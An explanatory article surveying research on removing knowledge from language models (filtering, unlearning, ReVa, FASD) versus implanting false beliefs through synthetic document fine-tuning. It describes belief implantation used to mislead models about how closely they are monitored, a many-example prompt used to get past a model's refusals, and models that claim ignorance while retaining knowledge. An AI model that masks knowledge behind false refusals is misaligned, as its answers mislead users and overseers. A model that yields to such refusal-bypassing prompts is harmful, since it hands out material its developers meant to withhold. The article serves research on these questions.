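# How language models handle knowledge gaps compared with implanted contradictions

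## Two ways to change what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and in the process it picks up facts such as capitals, drug side effects and baking temperatures. Developers sometimes want to change what a model knows. They can remove knowledge, which leaves a knowledge gap, or train the model to treat a false claim as true, which leaves an implanted falsehood. Either way, the model stops giving the right answer. A model with a gap may make up an answer or respond that it does not know, whereas a model with an implanted falsehood has learned a specific false answer, which may contradict other things it learned.

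"Know" and "believe" are shorthand here. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a post from the AI company Anthropic (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), counts a model as believing a claim if the model behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. The post leaves open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

### How facts get into a model

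A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training then slightly adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments. If thousands of recipes contain "preheat the oven to 350°F", the model comes to give "350" a high probability in that spot, and knowing the temperature means doing this across many different phrasings. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) measures knowledge by testing models on invented biographies, in which certain tokens are predictable only to a model that has learned the person's details, and counting success on those tokens as knowledge.

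Models learn facts gradually during pretraining and lose part of what they gain. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracks how OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, learns new facts during training. Each exposure to a fact made it slightly more probable, but part of that gain faded before the next exposure, so the model learned a fact only if the gains accumulated faster than they faded. The immediate gain was largest when a test used the wording the model had just been trained on, smaller when it rephrased the fact, and smallest when it required the model to combine facts.

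According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that models are more likely to answer a factual question correctly when the training text contains more documents related to it. The survey also describes models for which training on "A robin is a bird" did not change the probability of "Robins can fly", although the same models could draw the inference when both statements were in the prompt. A model that learns a fact therefore does not necessarily learn its consequences, and a developer who removes or replaces one fact cannot count on its consequences changing too.

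### Taking knowledge away

The usual reasons for removing knowledge are danger and privacy. A developer may not want a public model to help someone make a biological weapon, and European data protection law gives people some right to have their personal data erased. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives another kind of case, the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker sold for years and then withdrew because of cardiovascular risks. A model can still learn from old text that recommends it.

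Data filtering removes documents or passages on a topic from the training text before training starts, so that the model never learns the material. When Kandpal and colleagues removed the documents relevant to a fact before training, performance on that fact fell. Filtering should give the cleanest gap, since there is no old knowledge to recover, only whatever the filter missed or related documents reveal. But developers who discover a problem after training have to train the model again.

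Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge and trains it further to get rid of it. The developer needs two collections of data, a forget set with the content that should go and a retain set with the content that should stay. Gu and colleagues write the common objective as

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

where each loss is an average over its own set, and training changes the weights so as to make the total small. The retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction loss, or else a measure of how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original ones. The constant λ sets the exchange rate. With a small λ the model forgets aggressively and may lose general ability; with a large one it stays intact and may forget very little. What "forgetting" means depends on the forget loss, and there the methods split into three families.

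Rejection-based methods pair each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know", drawn from a bank of templates, and train the model to produce that reply. The forget loss is the negative logarithm of the refusal's probability. This loss does not penalise the model for still having the old knowledge, so at least some of that knowledge probably remains even when the model refuses.

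Feature-randomising methods change the network's activations, the list of numbers each layer computes for every token. RMU, the best-known of these methods, picks a random direction u and a scale c and penalises the squared distance between the activations on forget-set text and the vector c·u. Later layers then receive noise instead of a usable representation of the topic. A related method, ME+GD, works on the output and rewards the model for spreading its probability as evenly as possible over the next tokens, which comes closest of all these objectives to training for ignorance directly.

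Gradient-ascent methods reverse ordinary training on the forget set to lower the probability of the old answers. The plain version has no built-in stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) addresses this with the forget loss (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant and r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the original model. When r is close to zero, this loss is nearly flat, so training lowers the answer's probability more slowly.

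### Implanting a falsehood

Wang and colleagues list four uses for teaching a model something false. Researchers who build misbehaving models to study them need those models to hold particular beliefs about their own situation. A developer can overwrite hazardous knowledge with false information, so that an attacker who gets past the safeguards obtains useless instructions. False beliefs can also bait a model with bad aims into doing something easy to spot, or mislead it about how closely its operators watch it.

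Overwriting knowledge with false information has features of both unlearning and implanting a falsehood. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about four dangerous topics, then used a prompt containing 400 examples to get past its refusals. The model almost always produced the false version; its recipe for a Molotov cocktail listed orange juice, baking soda and mint. They describe this as unlearning, which fits its purpose, but the model ends up with an implanted falsehood. The same is true of a technique from Eldan and Russinovich (2023) that replaces forgotten facts with plausible substitutes. Gu and colleagues distinguish it from honest forgetting because a fabricated substitute misleads a user more than plain uncertainty does. When comparing how models react, it is more useful to classify these methods by their end state than by their purpose.

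Direct weight editing is the most targeted way to implant a claim. It finds a layer where the model retrieves a fact's object from its subject, then changes a weight matrix there so that the model retrieves a different object. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called AlphaEdit, which restricts the change to directions that should leave a large set of other facts unaffected.

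Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on many machine-written documents that all take the same claim for granted, imitating how the model first learned facts. Slocum and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use much the same pipeline, and both test it on claims such as that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C).

1. The researcher starts from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. The cake version does not stop at the oven. Its professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and they put olive oil, vinegar and boiling water in the batter. Spelling out background and consequences keeps the later documents from contradicting one another.
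2. A language model writes documents from the description in stages: first kinds of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), then specific ideas for each kind, then full texts. Wang and colleagues first boil the description down to a list of key facts and run these stages for each fact.
3. The writing model criticises and revises every draft to make it more realistic and consistent.
4. The researcher mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages and opens each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which does not count towards the loss. Both measures are there to stop the finished model from bringing up cake temperatures in conversations about something else.
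5. The target model, usually a finished chat model, trains on the mixture by plain next-token prediction, as in its original training.

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate. The model's answers typically began to favor the claim after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. Training on less varied data, made up of paraphrases of the universe context, worked about as well on direct questions about the claim, but it carried over less to tasks and reasoning in which the claim was only indirectly relevant.

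Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step strengthened belief substantially. In June 2025 they added a correction saying that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not been given the universe context, and revision had been making up for the omission. With the bug fixed, the benefit was modest. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helped, while a second left belief the same or slightly weaker.

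Other users change the method to suit their purpose. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes its variant in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Its researchers wanted models to act on the implanted claim during tests, but found that a model could recite the claim when asked and still ignore it in a task. They therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too. They also report side effects. The name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the synthetic text, and the open model gpt-oss-120b trailed off into gibberish in 2 to 10 per cent of cases. SDF models from different laboratories are thus not quite the same, and whether the claim surfaces unprompted depends partly on choices in step 4.

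The method does not require false claims. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic documents to teach a model about the specification that describes how it should behave. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims alongside 20 false ones. The true claims are a valuable control because a model might treat any implanted claim differently just because it came from synthetic text.

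### The two end states

Suppose a question has one right answer and several wrong ones. If the relevant fact has been completely removed, the model's probabilities depend only on the wording of the question and whatever else the model knows. Successfully implanting a falsehood makes the model favour one particular wrong answer over the right one under many phrasings. On a multiple-choice test with four equally plausible options, a model missing the fact should score about 25 per cent. The implanted falsehood, if it is among the options, should push the score well below that, which ignorance alone cannot reliably do.

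In practice, a gap does not make every answer equally likely. A model that had lost all knowledge of cake temperatures might still guess 350°F from its knowledge of roughly how hot kitchen ovens get. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models that had not been trained on the invented facts picked them more than 25 per cent of the time, because the phrasing of the questions gave hints. Gradient ascent can also overshoot, making a model avoid 350°F more than a guesser would. This is not strictly a gap, because the avoidance points to the answer. The original belief can also survive an implanted falsehood, with the model favouring 450°F but still representing 350°F somewhere.

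The cake claim is also a severe test. Slocum and colleagues class it as "egregious", meaning it conflicts with basic knowledge. False reports of events later than the model's training data are at the other end of their scale. These contradict nothing the model has read, so a result for the cake claim may not apply to them.

Both teams implanted the 450°F claim, but the removal example is hypothetical. Gu and colleagues, for instance, ran their unlearning experiments on biosecurity questions, with models of seven and eight billion weights. The replies below, all to the question of what temperature to bake a cake at, are invented to show the pattern.

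| State | Reply | Same question as multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | "Bake it at 285°F for about two hours." | A guess |
| Acknowledged ignorance | "I don't know the usual temperature for cakes." | "I don't know" if the test offers it, otherwise a guess |
| Masked knowledge | "I don't know the usual temperature for cakes." | 350°F |
| Implanted falsehood | "Bake it at 450°F." | 450°F |

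Acknowledged ignorance and masked knowledge produce the same sentence, so counting refusals cannot tell them apart. That requires a second question in another form. Confabulation and an implanted falsehood are just as hard to distinguish from one reply, since both are fluent and wrong. The useful follow-up in this case is a task that never mentions the claim. Slocum and colleagues asked their models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. If a model has absorbed the 450°F claim, it should affect all of these answers, whereas there is no particular reason for an improvised 285°F to recur.

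## Confabulation, acknowledged ignorance and masked knowledge

Language models usually respond to a knowledge gap by inventing an answer. Models that have lost knowledge of a topic mostly keep answering questions about it, and so far they have admitted ignorance at a high rate only after developers trained them to. But this training can teach a model to say "I don't know" while it still has the knowledge, or teach the response so weakly that one follow-up question changes it.

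### Three hard cases

A reply counts as confabulation or acknowledged ignorance only if the model lacks the knowledge, and as masked knowledge only if the model still has it. A researcher therefore has to find out what the model knows before classifying a reply, and some replies make this difficult.

A model that has lost the baking temperature for cakes may still guess 350°F by luck. The answer is right, but it has the same origin as a confabulation. The obvious check is to ask again in other words, and Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They ask Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other short factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and several settings for the randomness of token selection. When the model gets the original question wrong but answers any other version correctly, they conclude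 that it can reach the knowledge and call the error a "semantic illusion". If the model answers no version correctly but admits uncertainty in at least one, they classify the question as expressed uncertainty. They count a question as a confabulation only if the model gets it confidently wrong in every version.

Because one right answer is enough to rule out confabulation, extra attempts can only lower the number of confabulations counted, and a model that is guessing will sometimes be right if it gets enough attempts. In the "semantic illusion" group, the typical question was answered correctly in only 13 to 17 per cent of its paraphrases. Most of these correct answers probably reflect real traces of knowledge, since Kim, Gal and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not give the answer away, and names and dates are hard to guess. The rule would be nearly worthless for multiple-choice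 questions with four options, because repeated guessing could easily produce a right answer.

A model has masked knowledge when it refuses to answer a question but still knows the answer. One example comes from Gu and colleagues, who tested IDK+AP, a rejection-based method, on an eight-billion-parameter model (the paper calls it Llama 3 in one place and Qwen 3 in another). The trained model refused 15 per cent of open questions about hazardous biology, but its multiple-choice accuracy on that material fell only from 71.1 to 70.7 per cent. If it had lost the facts behind those refusals, and the refused questions were typical, accuracy should have fallen by about seven points.

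A model that says "I don't know" but answers when the user presses may or may not have been masking knowledge, and only the content of the new answer shows which. If the new answer is correct, the model had the knowledge all along. If it is made up, the model's first reply was accurate, but the model didn't stick to it.

### Why guessing is the default

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts c points for a wrong one and gives zero for "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

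p − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero exactly when p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With c = 3 it should be at least 75 per cent sure. With c = 0 the threshold is zero, so any answer with some chance of being right beats an admission. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of the popular benchmarks grade with c = 0, and that developers who tune their models to score well on them are therefore rewarding guesses.

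Removing a fact lowers p, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.05. But if the threshold is zero, the policy that scores best is the same before and after, and a model that has learned that policy will keep answering. Nothing about a gap as such produces an admission. (The argument is about what training rewards. It does not require the model to work out p for each question.)

Changing the instructions can reduce guessing on ordinary knowledge gaps, as we would expect if guessing is partly a habit that test conditions encourage. When the instructions asked only for an answer, Kim, Gal and colleagues classed 36 per cent of errors as confabulations and 2 per cent as expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, while semantic illusions hardly changed. These figures somewhat overstate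 the improvement, because a single "I don't know" in response to any version of a question removes it from the confabulation group. Seven detectors based on estimates of the model's uncertainty missed, on average, half of the confabulations that remained.

The models had never learned these facts, or had learned them badly. A similar prompt had much less effect on models whose gaps came from unlearning. Gu and colleagues instructed their models to refuse if they did not know the answer or were not confident, but those treated with feature-randomising or gradient-ascent methods still rarely refused. The two experiments used different models, questions and ways of counting, so the comparison is loose. Even so, unlearning may be able to remove a fact without leaving whatever signal a model normally uses to detect that it lacks one.

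### Familiar names and missing facts

Research on the internals of language models suggests what that signal might be. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) examined Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many directions, each intended to have one meaning. They found some directions that become active when the input contains a name the model can recall facts about, and others that become active for names it cannot. Strengthening a "known" direction led the model to make up facts about people who do not exist, while strengthening an "unknown" direction led it to refuse to answer questions about real people.

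*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that represent "can't answer" is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress that default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, the model recognizes the name and answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin does not suppress the default, so the model replies that it does not know. This mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name may have been familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall his papers.

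Recognising a name and retrieving a fact are separate processes, and the refusal depends on recognition. So if unlearning removes the facts about a person but leaves the name familiar, the model should confabulate, because recognising the name suppresses the refusal and there are no facts to retrieve. If the name also becomes unfamiliar, the model should more often say that it does not know.

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. A proper test would measure the familiarity features before and after unlearning, and compare models that lost only the facts with models that also lost the name. Still, there is reason to think that unlearning often creates the risky combination. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model that had memorised ten facts about each of 20 fictitious authors, and used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten. The average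 probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.31 for the targeted facts, to 0.62 for the other facts about the same authors, and to 0.66 for facts about unrelated authors. The forgetting did not spread between facts about the same person beyond the general damage that gradient ascent does. The names therefore probably stayed familiar, although this is an inference, not one of their findings. This may be common, because people who ask for the deletion of personal data typically list particular details.

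The closest thing to a demonstration comes from a study with a different purpose. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) tested whether a model tuned to talk like an online community reacts to news as that community would, even when it cannot recall the event. One event was the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, which came to light in April 2022. They identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) whose output most resembled the model's internal signature for the event, and scaled those heads' contribution almost to zero while the model ran. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha fell from 92.3 to 1.3 per cent, while accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 98 per cent. When they asked what had happened in Bucha in 2022, the model replied that Bucha is a town in Lower Austria, known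 for a castle with a history going back to the eighth century.

The familiarity account predicts this, since the model still treated Bucha as a familiar town. But the evidence is weak, because Gerard and colleagues did not measure recognition and their method blocks access to knowledge that remains in the weights. Under moderate suppression, their eight-billion-weight model hedged and lost part of the topic. It produced wholesale inventions only when they suppressed the heads further, whereas their one-billion-weight model started inventing with much less suppression. So a partial gap may leave a larger model with some signal that its knowledge is unreliable.

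Gerard and colleagues' main result is that models tuned to Russian or Ukrainian war bloggers, or to partisan American Twitter users, kept their community's way of responding after the deletion. When told that Western media were reporting crimes in Bucha, a model aligned with the Russian bloggers called the reports a "carefully orchestrated information provocation". Across five replies to the same prompt, the type of response varied little (an entropy below 0.7 bits, against more than 1.2 for the controls). The attitude behind a confabulation can be quite stable even if the invented details change between attempts, and a reader could mistake that stability for knowledge.

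### Refusals after unlearning

Gu and colleagues tested most directly whether models reply that they don't know when asked about knowledge they have lost through unlearning. Their main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with seven billion weights. They gave it about 1,200 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on hazardous biology, in open-ended form. An automatic filter counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer".

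After each refusal, they ran a second round. With the conversation still in view, they asked the model whether it was really sure that it did not know, and told it to answer only yes or no. They counted the model as holding firm if it said yes or refused again. The two-round rate is the share of all questions on which the model refused and then held firm. The last column below, which can be calculated from the other two, is the share of refusals on which it held firm. BLUR is a newer method related to RMU, which pushes activations towards a random direction.

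| Model | Refused (%) | Refused and held firm (%) | Refusals that survived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85 | 1.53 | 83 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 14 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 | 76 |
| ME+GD | 3.58 | 3.10 | 87 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41 | 26.17 | 41 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 75 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 | 98 |

The original model refused only 1.85 per cent of the questions, which is unsurprising because it answered 65 per cent of the multiple-choice versions correctly. The RMU model had lost most of that ability but refused no more often. Neither refusal rate is distinguishable from zero, because the refusal filter wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of ordinary answers when Gu and colleagues checked it against GPT-4.1-mini's judgements. Instead of refusing, the RMU model kept answering. For example, it made up a description of the withdrawn painkiller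 Vioxx.

Training the RMU model to say "I don't know" raised refusals to 63 per cent, but the model maintained fewer than half of them in the second round. Gu and colleagues call such rejections largely false, which seems too strong. If RMU did remove the knowledge, as they believe, then "I don't know" was true and the model's fault was failing to maintain it. The second round cannot show more than this, because a bare "no" does not reveal whether the model would then have given the real answer or an invented one. The yes-or-no format also favours any model that generally tends to say yes.

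Multiple-choice tests also let a model admit ignorance, but apparent admissions can be misleading. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, and models treated with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often. They then replaced E's text with an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California." The eight-billion-weight model unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 71.0 per cent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 71.1 per cent of the time, so the option's meaning made no difference. When they shuffled the position of the extra option in a further experiment, the NPO model's rates dropped to 19 and 18 per cent, about what random choice among five options would give.

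RMU did little better in the shuffled version, choosing "I don't know" 18 per cent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 16 per cent. The original model showed the clearest preference, at 10 per cent and 4 per cent, so the meaning of the words apparently affected its choice. Unlearning made models choose "I don't know" more often, but that choice depended less on what the words meant.

The gradient-ascent models had broken down more generally. On a test of world knowledge, the original Zephyr answered 1,591 questions correctly and the NPO version answered 53. The NPO version also failed every instruction-following item. It put nearly all its probability on a few tokens, often irrelevant ones, and could answer an open question with a string of repeated symbols. Such output is neither confabulation nor an admission of ignorance. The paper attributes the breakdown to a loss that can grow without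 limit, but that is true of plain gradient ascent and not of NPO, so the NPO model's collapse needs another explanation.

### How ReVa works

Gu and colleagues propose ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) as a remedy. It keeps RMU's training objective but replaces the random direction u with a vector r, which represents the network's state just before it generates an admission of ignorance.

To find r, they wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. They gave these to a model that had already been through RMU, along with a forceful instruction to admit uncertainty, and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. They then averaged the activations over the 20 questions to get one vector for each layer. A short round of training pulled the activations on hazardous-biology text towards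 r, while a heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text protected everything else. Layer 18 of 32 worked best. The training took about six minutes on two graphics cards, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP, and used no examples of refused biology questions.

This produced a first-round refusal rate close to that of ordinary "I don't know" training, but the model maintained three quarters of its refusals after the follow-up, compared with two fifths under ordinary training. When this was applied on top of BLUR, the model maintained nearly all of them. The model's general knowledge remained intact, with 1,592 correct answers.

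ReVa had almost no effect on the original model without RMU first. The refusal rate was 2.4 per cent and multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 65 per cent. Even after RMU, accuracy was 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so some knowledge may remain. The refusals did not carry over to multiple-choice tests, where the model picked "I don't know" in at most about 7 per cent of cases. In a longer test with rephrased follow-up questions, the refusal rate fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 52, 41, 32 and then 25 per cent in the fifth. A persistent user would therefore get an answer to most questions, though presumably an invented one in most cases. These results cover only hazardous biology.

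A more basic reservation is that ReVa attaches a refusal state to a topic. The model refuses because the text is about hazardous biology, not because it detects that a particular fact is missing. Its admission of ignorance is accurate as long as the developer has removed the material that the refusal covers. If RMU missed a fact, the model would still refuse to give it, and that fact would be masked knowledge.

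### Honest ignorance in models that read images

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, try to get the loss of knowledge and the admission to match by training for both at once. They work with multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and the knowledge in question is about fictitious people with a face and a biography. Their goal is what they call honest ignorance, and they give it three conditions:

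- When the model has to choose among options and may not refuse, the correct answer should have no special rank.
- The model should refuse questions about the forgotten people and only those.
- It should perform as well as before on everything else.

The first condition is stricter than low accuracy. Chen, Wen and colleagues want the correct option spread evenly over the ranks, because a model that always ranks the right answer last scores zero on a test, but anyone who notices the pattern can identify the right answer.

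Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. In one part of the training, the teacher is given a statement that the information is unavailable, the student model generates its own replies, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher can still produce the answer and might complete a name that the student has begun to write, so the method sets the teacher's probabilities for those completing tokens to zero before using them to train the student. Another part applies an NPO-style loss only to the words that carry the answer, such as "Jasper Norwood". The last part gives the teacher the correct answers to questions about people whose information the model should retain, and trains the student to match the teacher.

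On Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people fell from 62 to 5 per cent. Refusals can account for only a small part of that fall, because even when the model had to choose, it ranked the correct option first just 16 per cent of the time, second and third 30 per cent each, and last 24 per cent. The low share of first places could still have revealed something about the correct answer, so the researchers rotated the order of the options. Average accuracy was then 28 per cent, which would tell an attacker very little. The model's replies scored 4.4 on a five-point scale for appropriate refusal, and it wrongly refused only about 1 per cent of questions about people it should remember.

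These figures are better than those Gu and colleagues obtained, but the task was narrower. Two of the results also do not fit the claim that the knowledge is gone. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 40 per cent, down from 61, on the benchmark's separate test split, which also covers what the model should have forgotten. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B did much better, with the lower score of 7.5 per cent.

The other concerns what each part of the method does. If suppression removes the knowledge and refusal training teaches the model to admit ignorance, then suppression alone should leave a model that guesses. Chen and colleagues tested suppression alone, and the model still chose the right option 58 per cent of the time when it had to choose, close to where it started. With refusal training alone, the model refused well but still scored 50 per cent, a plain case of masked knowledge. Only the combination brought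 the figure down, to 16 per cent. So the two parts do not work independently, although the paper's title suggests they do. It is unclear which part removes the knowledge, or whether the joint training has instead hidden it more thoroughly than either part could alone.

### Models that never saw the data

With unlearning, there is always some doubt about whether the gap is real. Data filtering removes most of that doubt. Other researchers have filtered documents about hazardous biology; Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights from scratch. They compared three treatments:

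- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier considers medical.
- Token removal keeps the documents but replaces each medical token with a blank marker.
- Loss masking leaves the medical tokens visible as context but does not train the model to predict them.

Token removal worked best. The largest model trained this way did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and it scored near chance on two medical exams.

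When such a model has to answer health questions in its own words, it confabulates, and not very convincingly. One reply explained that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Another, more fluent, said that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Some answers were circular. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the token-filtered model gave correct answers at least ten times less often than the unfiltered model (the paper's text reports a factor of ten, and a figure caption up to twenty). Rathi and Radford scored the replies for relevance, coherence and correctness and did not count admissions of ignorance. The models were also small and had only light chat training, so they may never have learned to admit ignorance about anything. The result does show that a model can invent answers even when the knowledge is missing rather than hidden.

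Rathi and Radford then trained their 1.8-billion-weight chat models to decline consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests as usual, and tested them on new examples of both. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-removal result contrasts with work on toxic language, which suggests that refusal is harder to teach after filtering, perhaps because a model that has never met a topic has trouble recognising questions about it.

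Their explanation is that the token-removal model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it was not, which is easy. This also makes the boundary coarse. A simple classifier trained on the filtered models' activations could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as one trained on the unfiltered model's, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore get such a model to refuse medical questions as a whole, but would probably struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and attempt those about another.

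This fits the familiarity account fairly well. Token removal takes away the vocabulary along with the facts, so a medical term is as unfamiliar to the model as the name Michael Batkin, and the model can use that unfamiliarity as a cue to refuse. Document filtering can leave medical words in other documents, where the model becomes familiar with them without learning the facts. But unfamiliarity was not enough on its own. The same token-removal model invented answers freely before it had any refusal training, so a model also has to learn to refuse when a term is unfamiliar.

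Filtering removes knowledge more thoroughly than RMU does. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered 1.8-billion-weight model and then trained it on medical text again. It needed about one-thirteenth as many tokens as the token-removal model to recover normal performance, and most of the recovery came almost immediately. Much of the knowledge RMU had suppressed was evidently still in the weights, or at least easy to rebuild. An RMU model that invents an answer about Vioxx may therefore appear to any user to be confabulating, even though a developer with access to the weights could recover the knowledge with a little training.

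## How an implanted falsehood conflicts with related knowledge

Unlike a missing fact, an implanted falsehood can contradict much of what the model has learned about the same subject. This often causes no visible trouble, such as wavering answers or a return to the truth, because models rarely infer what a new claim implies for the rest of what they know. The conflict has more effect on how hard the claim is to implant and how widely the model uses it afterwards.

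### Three relations between a claim and what the model knows

- **Direct contradiction.** The model has already learned a different answer to the same question. Llama 3.3 70B had learned that Kansas voters rejected an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, so training it on the opposite result contradicts that outright.
- **Contradiction only through inference.** The model has learned nothing that denies the claim, but the claim and other things it has learned cannot all be true. Probably very few texts deny that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. A model that knows how little methane the air contains, and how poorly it reacts at ordinary temperatures, could still work out that the claim is wrong.
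- **No contradiction.** The claim fits everything the model has learned, as many reports of events after the end of its training data do.

Whether an implanted falsehood conflicts with a model's knowledge depends on the model as well as the claim. A false report about December 2024 contradicts nothing in a model whose training data ends in 2023, but it directly contradicts a newer model's training data. A claim can also conflict with a model's knowledge in more than one way. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, which directly contradicts the textbook formula and also implies the wrong year length for almost every planet.

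### The length of a year on Mars

A planet of mass m, moving at speed v on a circular orbit of radius r, needs an inward force of mv²/r to stay on it. The Sun's gravity supplies that force. Under an inverse cube law its strength is km/r³, where k is a constant that includes the Sun's mass. Setting the two equal gives

v = √k / r

and the period, which is the circumference divided by the speed, is

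T = 2πr / v = 2πr² / √k

So the period grows as the square of the distance. Under the real inverse square law, the same steps give a period that grows as the distance to the power 1.5. Choosing k so that the Earth still takes one year fixes the periods of all the other planets.

| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Period under inverse square (years) | Period under inverse cube (years) |
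|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 2.32 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.9 | 27.1 |

An implanted claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law conflicts with the length of a year on Mars, which ordinary training text gives many times as about 1.88 Earth years. To detect the conflict, a model would have to derive the new rule for orbital periods, apply it to Mars, recall the familiar figure and compare the two. Predicting the next word of an article about the inverse cube law doesn't require any of these steps.

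Even a model that noticed the conflict could resolve it in several ways. It could change the length of Mars's year to 2.32 Earth years, keep the year and move Mars closer, to 1.37 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, or suppose that some other force makes up the difference. The inverse cube law would also conflict with the stability of planetary orbits, because a planet nudged slightly off a circular orbit would drift into the Sun or away from it. An astronomer would give up the inverse cube law, but nothing in the training pushes the model to do so.

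### Must every falsehood clash somewhere?

There is a simple argument that an implanted falsehood can never fit in completely:

1. Every claim has consequences, and some consequences of a false claim are false.
2. The model already knows that some of those consequences are false.
3. The model connects the claim with its consequences.

If all three premises hold, every implanted falsehood conflicts with something the model knows. Philosophers have long studied how a rational agent should handle such conflicts, which they call belief revision. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) applies that work to language models and raises problems for each premise.

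**Claims have consequences.** This is true, but the consequences seldom follow from the claim alone. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the claim does not settle which. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. Denials are especially open-ended: if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is no obvious place to put him or her instead. With a wild claim, such as that the Moon is made of cheese, nobody could list the consequences. (Did the Apollo astronauts bring back cheese and call it rock?)

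Many consequences of a claim are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right conclusion also depends on an agent's other beliefs, so a strange answer from an edited model may be a reasoning failure or a sensible conclusion from strange premises. A false claim always has some false consequences, but there may therefore be no particular statement that the model should reject.

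**The model knows that some consequences of an implanted falsehood are false.** How much it knows varies greatly from claim to claim. The philosophers Quine and Ullian described beliefs as a web, with some near the core and others at the edge. The law of gravity is near the core. Another of Slocum and colleagues' claims, that the Jedek language of Peninsular Malaysia died out in March 2022, is at the edge. A model's training data may include the fact that people still speak Jedek, but little else the model knows depends on it. If a claim is about events after the training data ends, the model may not know that any of its consequences are false.

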